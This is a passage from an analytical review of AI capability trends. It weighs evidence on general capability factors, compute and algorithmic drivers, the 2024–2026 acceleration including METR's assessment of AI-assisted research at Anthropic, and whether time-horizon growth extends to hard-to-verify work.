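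*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds a strong rank correlation (0.88) between capability and release date across 757 models. The link between the ECI and time horizons is open to the same objection, because its R² of 0.85 is only slightly higher than the 0.80 that the two unrelated skills in the example would produce.

### Tests that remove the trend

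One way to answer the objection is to estimate the typical score on each benchmark at each date and subtract it from each model's score. The difference, called the residual, shows how far the model is above or below what was typical at the time. In the example, the residuals are only random variation, so their correlation across benchmarks is zero, whereas a shared general capability would make it positive.

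Krakauer and Zhu both ran this test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) did something similar with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Zhu's percentages are shares of common variance when he extracts three factors.

| Study | Sample | Removed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
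| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component explains 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, main analysis | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor has 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one entry per model | 89 models, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor has 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Number of parameters | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48 |

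The general factor shrinks in every case but doesn't disappear. Krakauer's residuals had an average correlation of 0.71, and all ten pairs were positive. If the skills were related only because they all improved over time, these correlations should have been close to zero. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor in both his data and Zhu's.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. In Zhu's main analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. For the 58 models with known training compute, the share fell by 16.5 points when he removed release date alone and by 9.3 points when he removed both date and compute. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are larger. That would explain why removing compute added little, but not why it made the fall smaller. The smaller fall may just reflect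 the small sample.

Subtracting a straight trend line can also fail to remove all of the effect of release date. If progress sped up in 2024, the line is too high in the middle of the period and too low at both ends on every benchmark. Models released at the same time then have similar residuals across benchmarks, even if the benchmarks measure unrelated skills. Subtracting the trend can also hide a general capability that does exist, because if that capability grew steadily, most of the evidence for it is removed with the trend.

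Comparing models from a short period avoids the need to fit a trend. Krakauer had scores on four benchmarks for seven models released between April and September 2024. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, far above the 0.19 that release date alone produced over six months in the example. But with seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about zero to 0.96.

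The average correlation was only 0.43 for the four models released after that. Krakauer interprets this as the general factor breaking up when developers introduced models specialised for reasoning, but acknowledges that four models can't establish this. Scores on the older benchmarks were also near their maximum by then, which leaves little real variation to correlate.

A larger study gives some evidence against a break-up of general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) divided 53 models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. Capability benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other than safety benchmarks did, by 0.21 in the older group and 0.38 in the newer one. The gap could have grown because the safety correlations fell, so it doesn't prove that capability became more general. Each group may also span enough time for release dates to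 affect the correlations.

Developers often release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one together. If the large model leads by a similar amount in every domain, release date can't explain the lead, but its extra compute could. A stricter test would compare models with the same release date and similar compute.

None of these studies makes that comparison. Kearns comes closest to isolating the effect of size. His 19 tasks range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm, and the number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in the scores he examined. After he removed the effect of size, a correlation of 0.48 remained. It could still come from other shared causes, such as the amount of training data or newer methods, because he didn't also remove the effect of release date.

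Another study, *AGC-Bench* (2026), found a general factor in creativity. Across 83 models tested in six creative domains, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. It still explained 76.8% after the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was removed. *AGC-Bench* treats this as evidence of a distinct creative ability. But its robustness checks don't control for release date, so much of the factor could reflect newer models being better in all six domains.

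Ho and colleagues checked whether developers improve only the skills they are measured on. They made two estimates of capability, one from benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores and one from benchmarks on which they hadn't. The estimate from reported benchmarks was 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Progress therefore seems to extend beyond the benchmarks that developers report, though developers may train on similar tasks without reporting the scores.

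Zhu tested whether general scores predict performance on benchmarks of professional work and tool use. He held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With a different prediction method, the three factors did worse than the average. The average was therefore nearly as useful as the three factors, but this test didn't remove the date trend either.

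The evidence favours a general factor that isn't only an effect of models' release dates. The evidence is much weaker on whether that factor is one underlying ability or many skills that improve with the same inputs.

### One factor, different growth rates

Even perfect evidence for a single general capability wouldn't explain why doubling times are similar across domains. A factor analysis normally rescales every benchmark to the same standard deviation, which removes any difference in how fast scores have risen. Suppose general capability grows steadily, and each unit of it adds one point to a software score and three points to a mathematics score. The two scores would be perfectly correlated and have equal weights in the first component, even though the mathematics score rises three times as fast.

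In Krakauer's data, all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, from 0.44 to 0.46. But scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU rose by 9 percentage points a year, while those on the MATH contest problems rose by 34. Benchmarks with similar weights can therefore improve at very different rates. Part of this difference comes from MMLU scores nearing their maximum, so it doesn't measure how fast horizons grew.

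The number of doublings per year is the yearly gain in log-odds divided by METR's slope, β. In Ho and colleagues' formula, that gain is α times the yearly gain in C, so

doublings per year = α × yearly gain in C ÷ β

For METR's software tasks, the conversion to horizons and a β of 0.6 imply an α of about 3.2. With C rising by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles 2.9 times a year.

Suppose that computer use depends on the same general capability but has an α of 1.6. If β is also 0.6, its horizon doubles every 8.2 months, half as fast as in software. If β is 0.3, the horizon doubles every 4.1 months, as it does in software. The doubling times are therefore equal only if the ratio of α to β is the same in both domains.

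A wider spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length lowers α and β together, so their ratio stays about the same. But this doesn't explain why an hour of human work should correspond to the same increase in general capability in mathematics as in computer use.

Skills can also have similar doubling times without a general factor. The two unrelated skills in the calendar example grow at exactly the same rate because the example gives them the same trend. Growth rates and correlations between models cannot be inferred from each other.

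Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but these can't show whether the domains progress at the same rate, because Epoch scales them all to match the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model performs on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160 would. The scores can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but if all models improved faster at mathematics than at software, the scaling would remove that difference from the scores.

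## Whether compute or other shared inputs drive the rates

Models that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others, either because of one general ability or because many skills depend on the same inputs. Those inputs include the computing power (compute) that developers use for training, the efficiency of their algorithms, reinforcement learning, and the compute that models use while they work. Since late 2025, AI systems' help with AI research has probably become important too.

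### From inputs to scores

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. More compute lets developers train a larger model on more text, which improves its predictions. The text includes program code, mathematics, medicine and law, so the gains reach many domains at once. Better algorithms have much the same effect as more compute. If a new method needs half the compute to reach the same result, researchers say effective compute has doubled.

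Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and uses tasks the developer has chosen. Since 2024, developers have used it to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These models can also use more inference compute, the compute used to run a model rather than train it, on harder problems. The amount used can change a horizon a great deal. In Lyptus Research's cybersecurity tests, for example, raising the token limit fivefold more than tripled one model's horizon.

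As with a general capability, shared inputs produce equal doubling times only if a given increase in those inputs multiplies the horizon by about the same factor in every domain.

### Why matching growth curves prove little

Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Kwa and colleagues cite a 10,000-fold increase over the six years from GPT-2 to 2025, or about 4.6-fold a year.

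Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared OpenAI's compute with its models' software horizons from 2018 to 2025. They used the company's spending to estimate its compute for training and experiments. On a logarithmic plot, compute and horizons both followed roughly straight lines with almost the same slope.

That match is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will match in this way, even if they are unrelated. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Whitfill and colleagues use. The software horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year, so it doubled 2.6 times for every doubling of staff. Neither this ratio nor the equivalent one for compute proves that the input produced the trend.

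To separate the causes, researchers need cases in which the inputs change differently. They can compare models that share algorithms but differ in compute, or look at what else changed when progress sped up. Comparing developers could also help, but they keep most of the relevant figures secret.

### Models that differ mainly in compute

Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but were trained with nearly the same methods. They ran METR's software tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does. For the Qwen models, they converted benchmark scores into horizons with METR's cross-domain method.

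Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both model families and across benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after the researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which made some sizes use compute less efficiently than others. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95%.

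The horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to an estimated power of 0.454, so ten times as much compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

This is much better evidence than the matching growth curves, because neither release date nor new algorithms can explain differences within a family. It also addresses the gap in the shared-input explanation, since a given increase in compute lengthened horizons by a similar factor on different benchmarks. But some of that similarity could come from METR's shortcut of using the software value of β for every benchmark. The sample is also small, with only two families, both from 2024, before reasoning models became common.

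With an exponent of 0.454, compute growth of 4.5-fold a year would by itself double the horizon about once a year. The original software trend has a seven-month doubling time, or 1.76 doublings a year, so better algorithms and everything else must account for the remaining 0.8 or so.

Whitfill and colleagues do a similar calculation and estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9- to 37-fold. They get this figure by subtracting compute's contribution from the total, so it includes anything else that lengthened horizons, such as reinforcement learning or more inference compute.

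A more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier and was less capable. This is consistent with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which better algorithms can outweigh a smaller training run. But algorithmic progress in that model is whatever compute doesn't explain, so the model can fit almost any single case after the fact.

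### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to forecast what happens if developers can't keep increasing compute at the same pace. It starts from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. The symbol ε is the power of 0.454 from the tests within model families.

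They next assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which also need compute. Good ideas may become harder to find, so in their model algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. After an adjustment period of some months,

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

where r is how much research gains from more experiments. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate g, the two equations combine into

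growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × g

If g halves, the horizon grows half as fast and its doubling time doubles. Slower compute growth limits both the size of training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, which fits METR's original trend fairly well.

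The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which *The Information* reported. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 at the end of 2028. A milestone three doublings beyond that point would come 21 months late, and one six doublings beyond it would come 42 months late. The 80% horizon is a few doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone.

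The delays would be even longer if compute brings diminishing gains, as the levelling-off among the largest models may indicate. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing gains, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

These forecasts assume that compute, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly. If AI systems could do much of the research, research labour could grow far faster, and the main model excludes that possibility. The main model also assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate up to 2025, which newer data contradict.

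### The speed-up since 2024

Progress sped up in several series at roughly the same time. The table lists the rates from METR, Ho and colleagues, Lyptus and AISI.

| Series | Slower rate | Faster rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software horizon (METR) | Doubling every 6.4 months, 2019–2025 | Every 2.9 months, since 2024 | 2.2-fold |
| ECI, best models | 0.35 units a year, before April 2024 | 0.69 units a year, after April 2024 | 2.0-fold |
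| Cyber horizon (Lyptus) | Doubling every 9.8 months, since 2019 | Every 5.7 months, since 2024 | 1.7-fold |
| Cyber horizon (AISI) | Doubling every 8 months, earlier estimate | Every 4.7 months, since late 2024 | 1.7-fold |

The speed-ups are similar in size, but their dates are less certain than they look in the table. Only the ECI date came from a search for when the trend changed. The other researchers chose their starting dates. In the first and third rows, the slower period also includes the fast years, so the true speed-up is probably larger.

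Faster growth in compute doesn't seem to be the cause, because OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly steady rate through 2025. Suppose compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and contributed one doubling of the horizon a year, as before. If the horizon now doubles every four months, the other inputs together must contribute two doublings a year instead of 0.8. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 21-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

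Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links faster progress to reasoning models. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's software horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

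Some other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. Epoch can't tell which feature of reasoning models caused the change, because developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months that models began writing out their reasoning.

Reasoning models could have caused the change that Ho and colleagues found in the ECI, even though OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the change. The fitted line can bend but can't jump, so if the data contain a sudden jump, the line has to start rising early, and the estimated date could easily be several months too early.

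Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch's analysis, didn't speed up. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning programs, with only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. A computer can score the results, so progress on WeirdML should also have sped up if the acceleration extended to all checkable tasks. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

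The speed-up is good evidence that software, mathematics and cybersecurity share at least one cause of progress, but much weaker evidence for a cause that affects all work. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI developers have worked on directly. The three also overlap, because the ECI includes programming and mathematics benchmarks.

#### Whether the expansion of reinforcement learning will fade

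In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Matheus Popst argues that the faster progress may be temporary because developers are scaling up methods that are expensive to expand. In this view, early increases were cheap because developers started from a very low level, but later increases will be expensive.

To illustrate this objection, suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and the developer raises that share tenfold each year while total compute grows 4.5-fold. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 45-fold a year. After two years it takes up the whole budget and can then grow only as fast as the budget. If horizons scale with this compute to the same power of 0.454, its contribution to horizon growth falls from 2.5 doublings a year to one.

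In practice the slowdown would come sooner and more gradually, because a developer also needs compute for pretraining. Nobody outside the companies knows the real shares of compute, and the power for reinforcement learning could be quite different. Researchers might also find more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning.

If the boost from reinforcement learning fades, progress in software, mathematics and cybersecurity should slow at about the same time, while domains that gained little from it should continue at their earlier rates. That hadn't clearly happened by late 2026. AISI found that two of the leading models of 2026 performed above its cybersecurity trend, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests a second speed-up.

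### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of what drives progress at a leading developer. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

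The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If this index relates to software horizons as the ordinary ECI does, this speed-up would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months.

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.7 before METR included new unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace.

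#### The case for a one-time jump

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually produces a one-time gain. Allowing for this, Ord finds that progress sped up only 1.4-fold. Estimates by Whitfill and colleagues make such a jump plausible. If a developer uses five times the compute expected from its trend, the horizon gains about one extra doubling, or four months of progress at the recent rate.

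In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd also considers whether an unusually large increase in training compute explains Mythos's scores. He adds that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only slightly above the trend in METR's 50% horizon and roughly on trend at 80%.

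Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, which would also fit with catching up. METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic had been behind, or that its models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. If Anthropic had been behind, some of its speed-up came from catching up and not from faster progress across the field.

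METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic was still using more compute, and that growth may account for much of the progress both before and after October 2025. METR's claim that compute didn't begin to grow faster is hard to reconcile with Ord's explanation if Mythos's training run was far above trend, but a single large run is compatible with steady average growth over the whole period.

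Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main one Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says that the unpublished evidence, which outsiders can't check, made it take the twofold estimate more seriously.

#### How much comes from AI assistance

METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI assistance adds about 0.7 to the original rate of 1 and other causes add about 0.2. METR is very uncertain about this share and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

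Part of the public case that AI contributed to the speed-up is that, as Rodriguez notes, the faster trend began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. A burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for so long. The interviews also support a role for AI, with one researcher describing how they found promising directions by giving Claude many ideas to try.

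Other measures of AI assistance are hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from the eightfold figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

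Doubling researchers' output wouldn't double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include researchers in their model, research labour has a weight of about two-thirds. If compute for experiments stays the same and research has constant returns, doubling the labour raises the rate of algorithmic progress about 1.6-fold. Suppose the horizon was doubling three times a year, with one doubling from training compute and two from everything else. The two doublings from everything else would rise to 3.2, making the total 4.2 a year, or 1.4 times the original rate.

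Researchers would have to be about three times as productive to produce the share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. This is a large gain but far below the employees' own estimates. METR writes that a clear speed-up was surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

This account also fits Popst's argument that AI assistance can't have caused the ECI to speed up in 2024, because AI coding tools weren't good enough to help researchers much until at least 18 months later. METR dates the speed-up at Anthropic from October 2025, 18 months after the ECI's change in April 2024. The expansion of reinforcement learning could explain the earlier change, and AI assistance could explain much of the later one.

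#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

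The overall speed-up is therefore better supported than the 80% share. Outsiders can compare the public models. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Comparing scores can't show how much of the progress came from AI assistance.

METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up because Anthropic's index concentrates on checkable tasks and because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. However, the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

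According to Rodriguez's account of the report, mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster. They should have if AI assistance were improving all skills equally. The benchmarks may not capture some of the progress, since AI systems have recently helped to solve famous open problems. Still, the result is a reason not to apply Anthropic's 1.9-fold figure to every domain.

### Which inputs reach every domain

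Pretraining compute and more efficient algorithms affect the most domains because they improve the model that developers then adapt for software, mathematics, science or computer use. The tests on Llama and Qwen suggest that the gains are similar across benchmarks. These inputs may not help systems that aren't language models, such as Tesla's driving software. More pretraining should help a language model that operates a computer to plan better, but the model may need separate practice to click accurately.

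Inference compute helps when a model can improve its work by reasoning for longer, checking it or trying again. It helps less when only the first attempt counts or the model needs information it can't get. Reinforcement learning directly improves performance on the tasks developers choose, which are mostly checkable, and any wider benefit depends on how well the skills transfer to other tasks.

AI assistance could affect progress in every domain if it produces better general algorithms, or in only a few if researchers use it mainly to build more training tasks in software. Anthropic's redactions make it impossible to tell which has happened at the company.

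The inputs that help the widest range of domains, such as pretraining, can explain a doubling time close to the original seven months, but not the recent one of about four months. The faster rate seems to have also required reinforcement learning and inference compute, whose effects are clearest in programming and mathematics. A domain that gains as much from pretraining as software does, but hardly at all from these newer methods, could still be improving at the original rate.

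## Whether the trend extends to work that is hard to check

The faster growth since 2024 seems to depend on reinforcement learning and on letting models use more compute while they work. Both methods work best when a computer can score the result, and a computer can do so in nearly all the domains with measured doubling times. The trend may therefore not hold for work such as choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

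### Why checkable tasks may advance together

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and training can involve a very large number of attempts. Developers can score code cheaply by running its tests. If an expert paid $50 an hour has to spend half an hour scoring each attempt instead, a million attempts would take 500,000 hours and cost $25 million to score.

Disagreement among experts makes this worse. Suppose half the attempts are good, and the scorers judge any attempt correctly only 70% of the time. Good attempts pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, a difference of 40 percentage points, whereas a perfect test would give a difference of 100. Detecting a difference 2.5 times smaller takes about six times as many attempts. If the scorers all make the same mistakes, more attempts don't help, and the model learns to produce whatever they wrongly approve of.

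Easy checks also help a model after training. If a model has a 30% chance of writing a correct program, and tests can identify a correct one, five independent attempts raise the chance of success to 83%. Without a test, choosing the best of the five attempts is a guess. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification, rather than to larger models.

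These advantages apply in any subject with definite answers. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe large gains during 2025, mostly without larger training runs, on questions whose answers are easy to verify. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to 25%.

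Checkability could therefore be a common cause of progress in software, mathematics and science questions.

### Slow or disputed feedback

Some work is hard to check because the result takes a long time to appear. If finding out whether a research direction was good takes six months, a developer can complete only two rounds of feedback a year. Other work is hard to check because people disagree about the result. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

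If training on checkable tasks improves performance only on similar tasks, progress on work that is hard to check should show little of the recent acceleration. If the time horizon for that work still doubles every seven months while the horizon for software doubles every four, the ratio of the software horizon to the other doubles about every nine months.

Training on checkable tasks might instead teach general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. If so, progress on work that is hard to check should also have sped up, perhaps after a delay. The time horizon for such work could be short in either case, so the useful evidence is whether the horizon's growth rate rose after 2024. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR's figure of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic likewise covers only well-specified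 tasks.

Robotics provides some evidence that skills carry over to work that is hard to check. Checking a robot's work means looking at the physical world, because the program that controls its gripper may report success while the cup is still on the shelf. Mistakes can also be irreversible. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, general-purpose models with suitable control software matched or beat specially trained systems on many robotics benchmarks. In an early evaluation, Astra outperformed such systems without any training on the specific tasks.

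This suggests that general models can transfer their knowledge and reasoning to a new domain. It is weaker evidence about work with disputed results, because a robotics benchmark still needs a definite test of success. The Astra evaluations also differed in how much task information they provided and how many actions they allowed, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Messy tasks in METR's original study

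Kwa and colleagues ran an early test of whether the software trend holds for messier work by splitting their tasks into halves by messiness. Models did worse on the messier half but improved about as fast on it, gaining about 40 percentage points on both halves.

Equal gains in percentage points don't always mean equal gains in log-odds, which determine how fast a horizon grows. Suppose success rose from 10% to 50% on the messier tasks and from 40% to 80% on the cleaner ones. The models would have improved slightly faster on the messier tasks, where the log-odds would have risen by 2.2, compared with 1.8 on the cleaner ones. With starting points like these, the analysis gives no sign that messiness slows progress.

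However, a messy task isn't necessarily hard to check, and a computer could score every task in this study. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring limits the format of solutions and tends to reduce the need for value judgments. The study also first appeared in March 2025, only six months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

In later work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when their work was scored holistically instead of with an algorithm. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be badly organised. This is again a difference in level. Researchers would have to score models from several dates in both ways to find a growth rate.

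### METR's update of November 2026

METR's November update tests the trend on longer tasks, including some work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That is close to the other software estimates since 2024, so the trend shows no sign of slowing on the longer tasks. However, the times people need to complete the new tasks are estimates, and a consistent error in them would distort the rate.

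The judgment tasks relate to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". METR's employees still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than practical usefulness.

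These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could represent one doubling of the horizon or five. To measure a horizon for evaluation design, METR would need assignments of many lengths, human completion times for each, and an agreed standard for success. With 50 assignments, six attempts at each and one hour of expert review per attempt, scoring one model would take 300 hours.

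Philosophical arguments are also a problem because they often have no agreed correct score. If a model's score differs from the human scorers', it may be wrong or it may be defensible. The model's measured performance therefore depends partly on whose judgment counts as correct.

Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised simple readings of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The update is good evidence that AI capability is lower on tasks that require judgment, but the growth rate on those tasks remains unknown.

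#### Open-ended research with a measurable result

Judgment tasks are usually both open-ended and hard to score, so poor results on them don't show which property causes the difficulty. METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun helps separate the two. In this public competition, volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. They can change the training method, but anyone can measure the result.

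METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a training speed record from March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, also newer, made it about 1.5% faster. The competition's maintainer considered about 70% of the AI systems' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

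Volunteers had already made training more than 20 times faster, so even gains this small were hard to find. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly because they spend so much time on ideas that fail. By that estimate, the two newer models' gains would take a person roughly 16 and 24 hours.

METR's software horizons for the best models of early 2026 were similarly long. The comparison is very rough, because METR is uncertain about the human times and because the AI systems could spend more than the equivalent human work would cost. Still, it suggests that AI performance on an open-ended task needn't lag far behind performance on ordinary software work if the result is easy to measure.

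### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies' internal data show how models perform on work that people wanted done. OpenAI published monthly success rates in September 2026, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. In November, OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

The agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run models for users, with launching training runs at 35%. The coding tasks had the lowest rate even though tests can catch many errors in code, so success rates don't simply rise with ease of checking. But the coding tasks may have been longer, and code that passes simple tests may still fail in a large system.

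The data also provide little evidence about the work that is hardest to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents took on increasingly complex and long-running work between January and August, but that researchers still rarely used them for high-level planning. The success rates therefore mostly cover implementation, experiments and related technical work.

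#### Naam's argument

Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives estimated 80% horizons of about six and nine hours, which are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure, respectively. The gap is somewhat smaller than the 40- to 100-fold gap that METR found between software and computer use in 2025.

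Part of Naam's gap probably comes from the definition of human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's and Google's researchers already know their own systems. In METR's small test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that range applies here, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about two- to sevenfold. Naam puts the difference METR found at up to tenfold and points out that his gap is much larger.

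A gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work matters less if both improve at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up even a 100-fold difference. His more important claim is that growth itself is slower. He argues that from June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far less than METR's trend would predict.

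### Why 50% and 80% horizons can diverge

OpenAI's success rates look different at 50%. The company reports them for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, whose midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. These are one doubling apart, so the difference in log-odds between the two groups is the slope, β. The logistic formula then gives a horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
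|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

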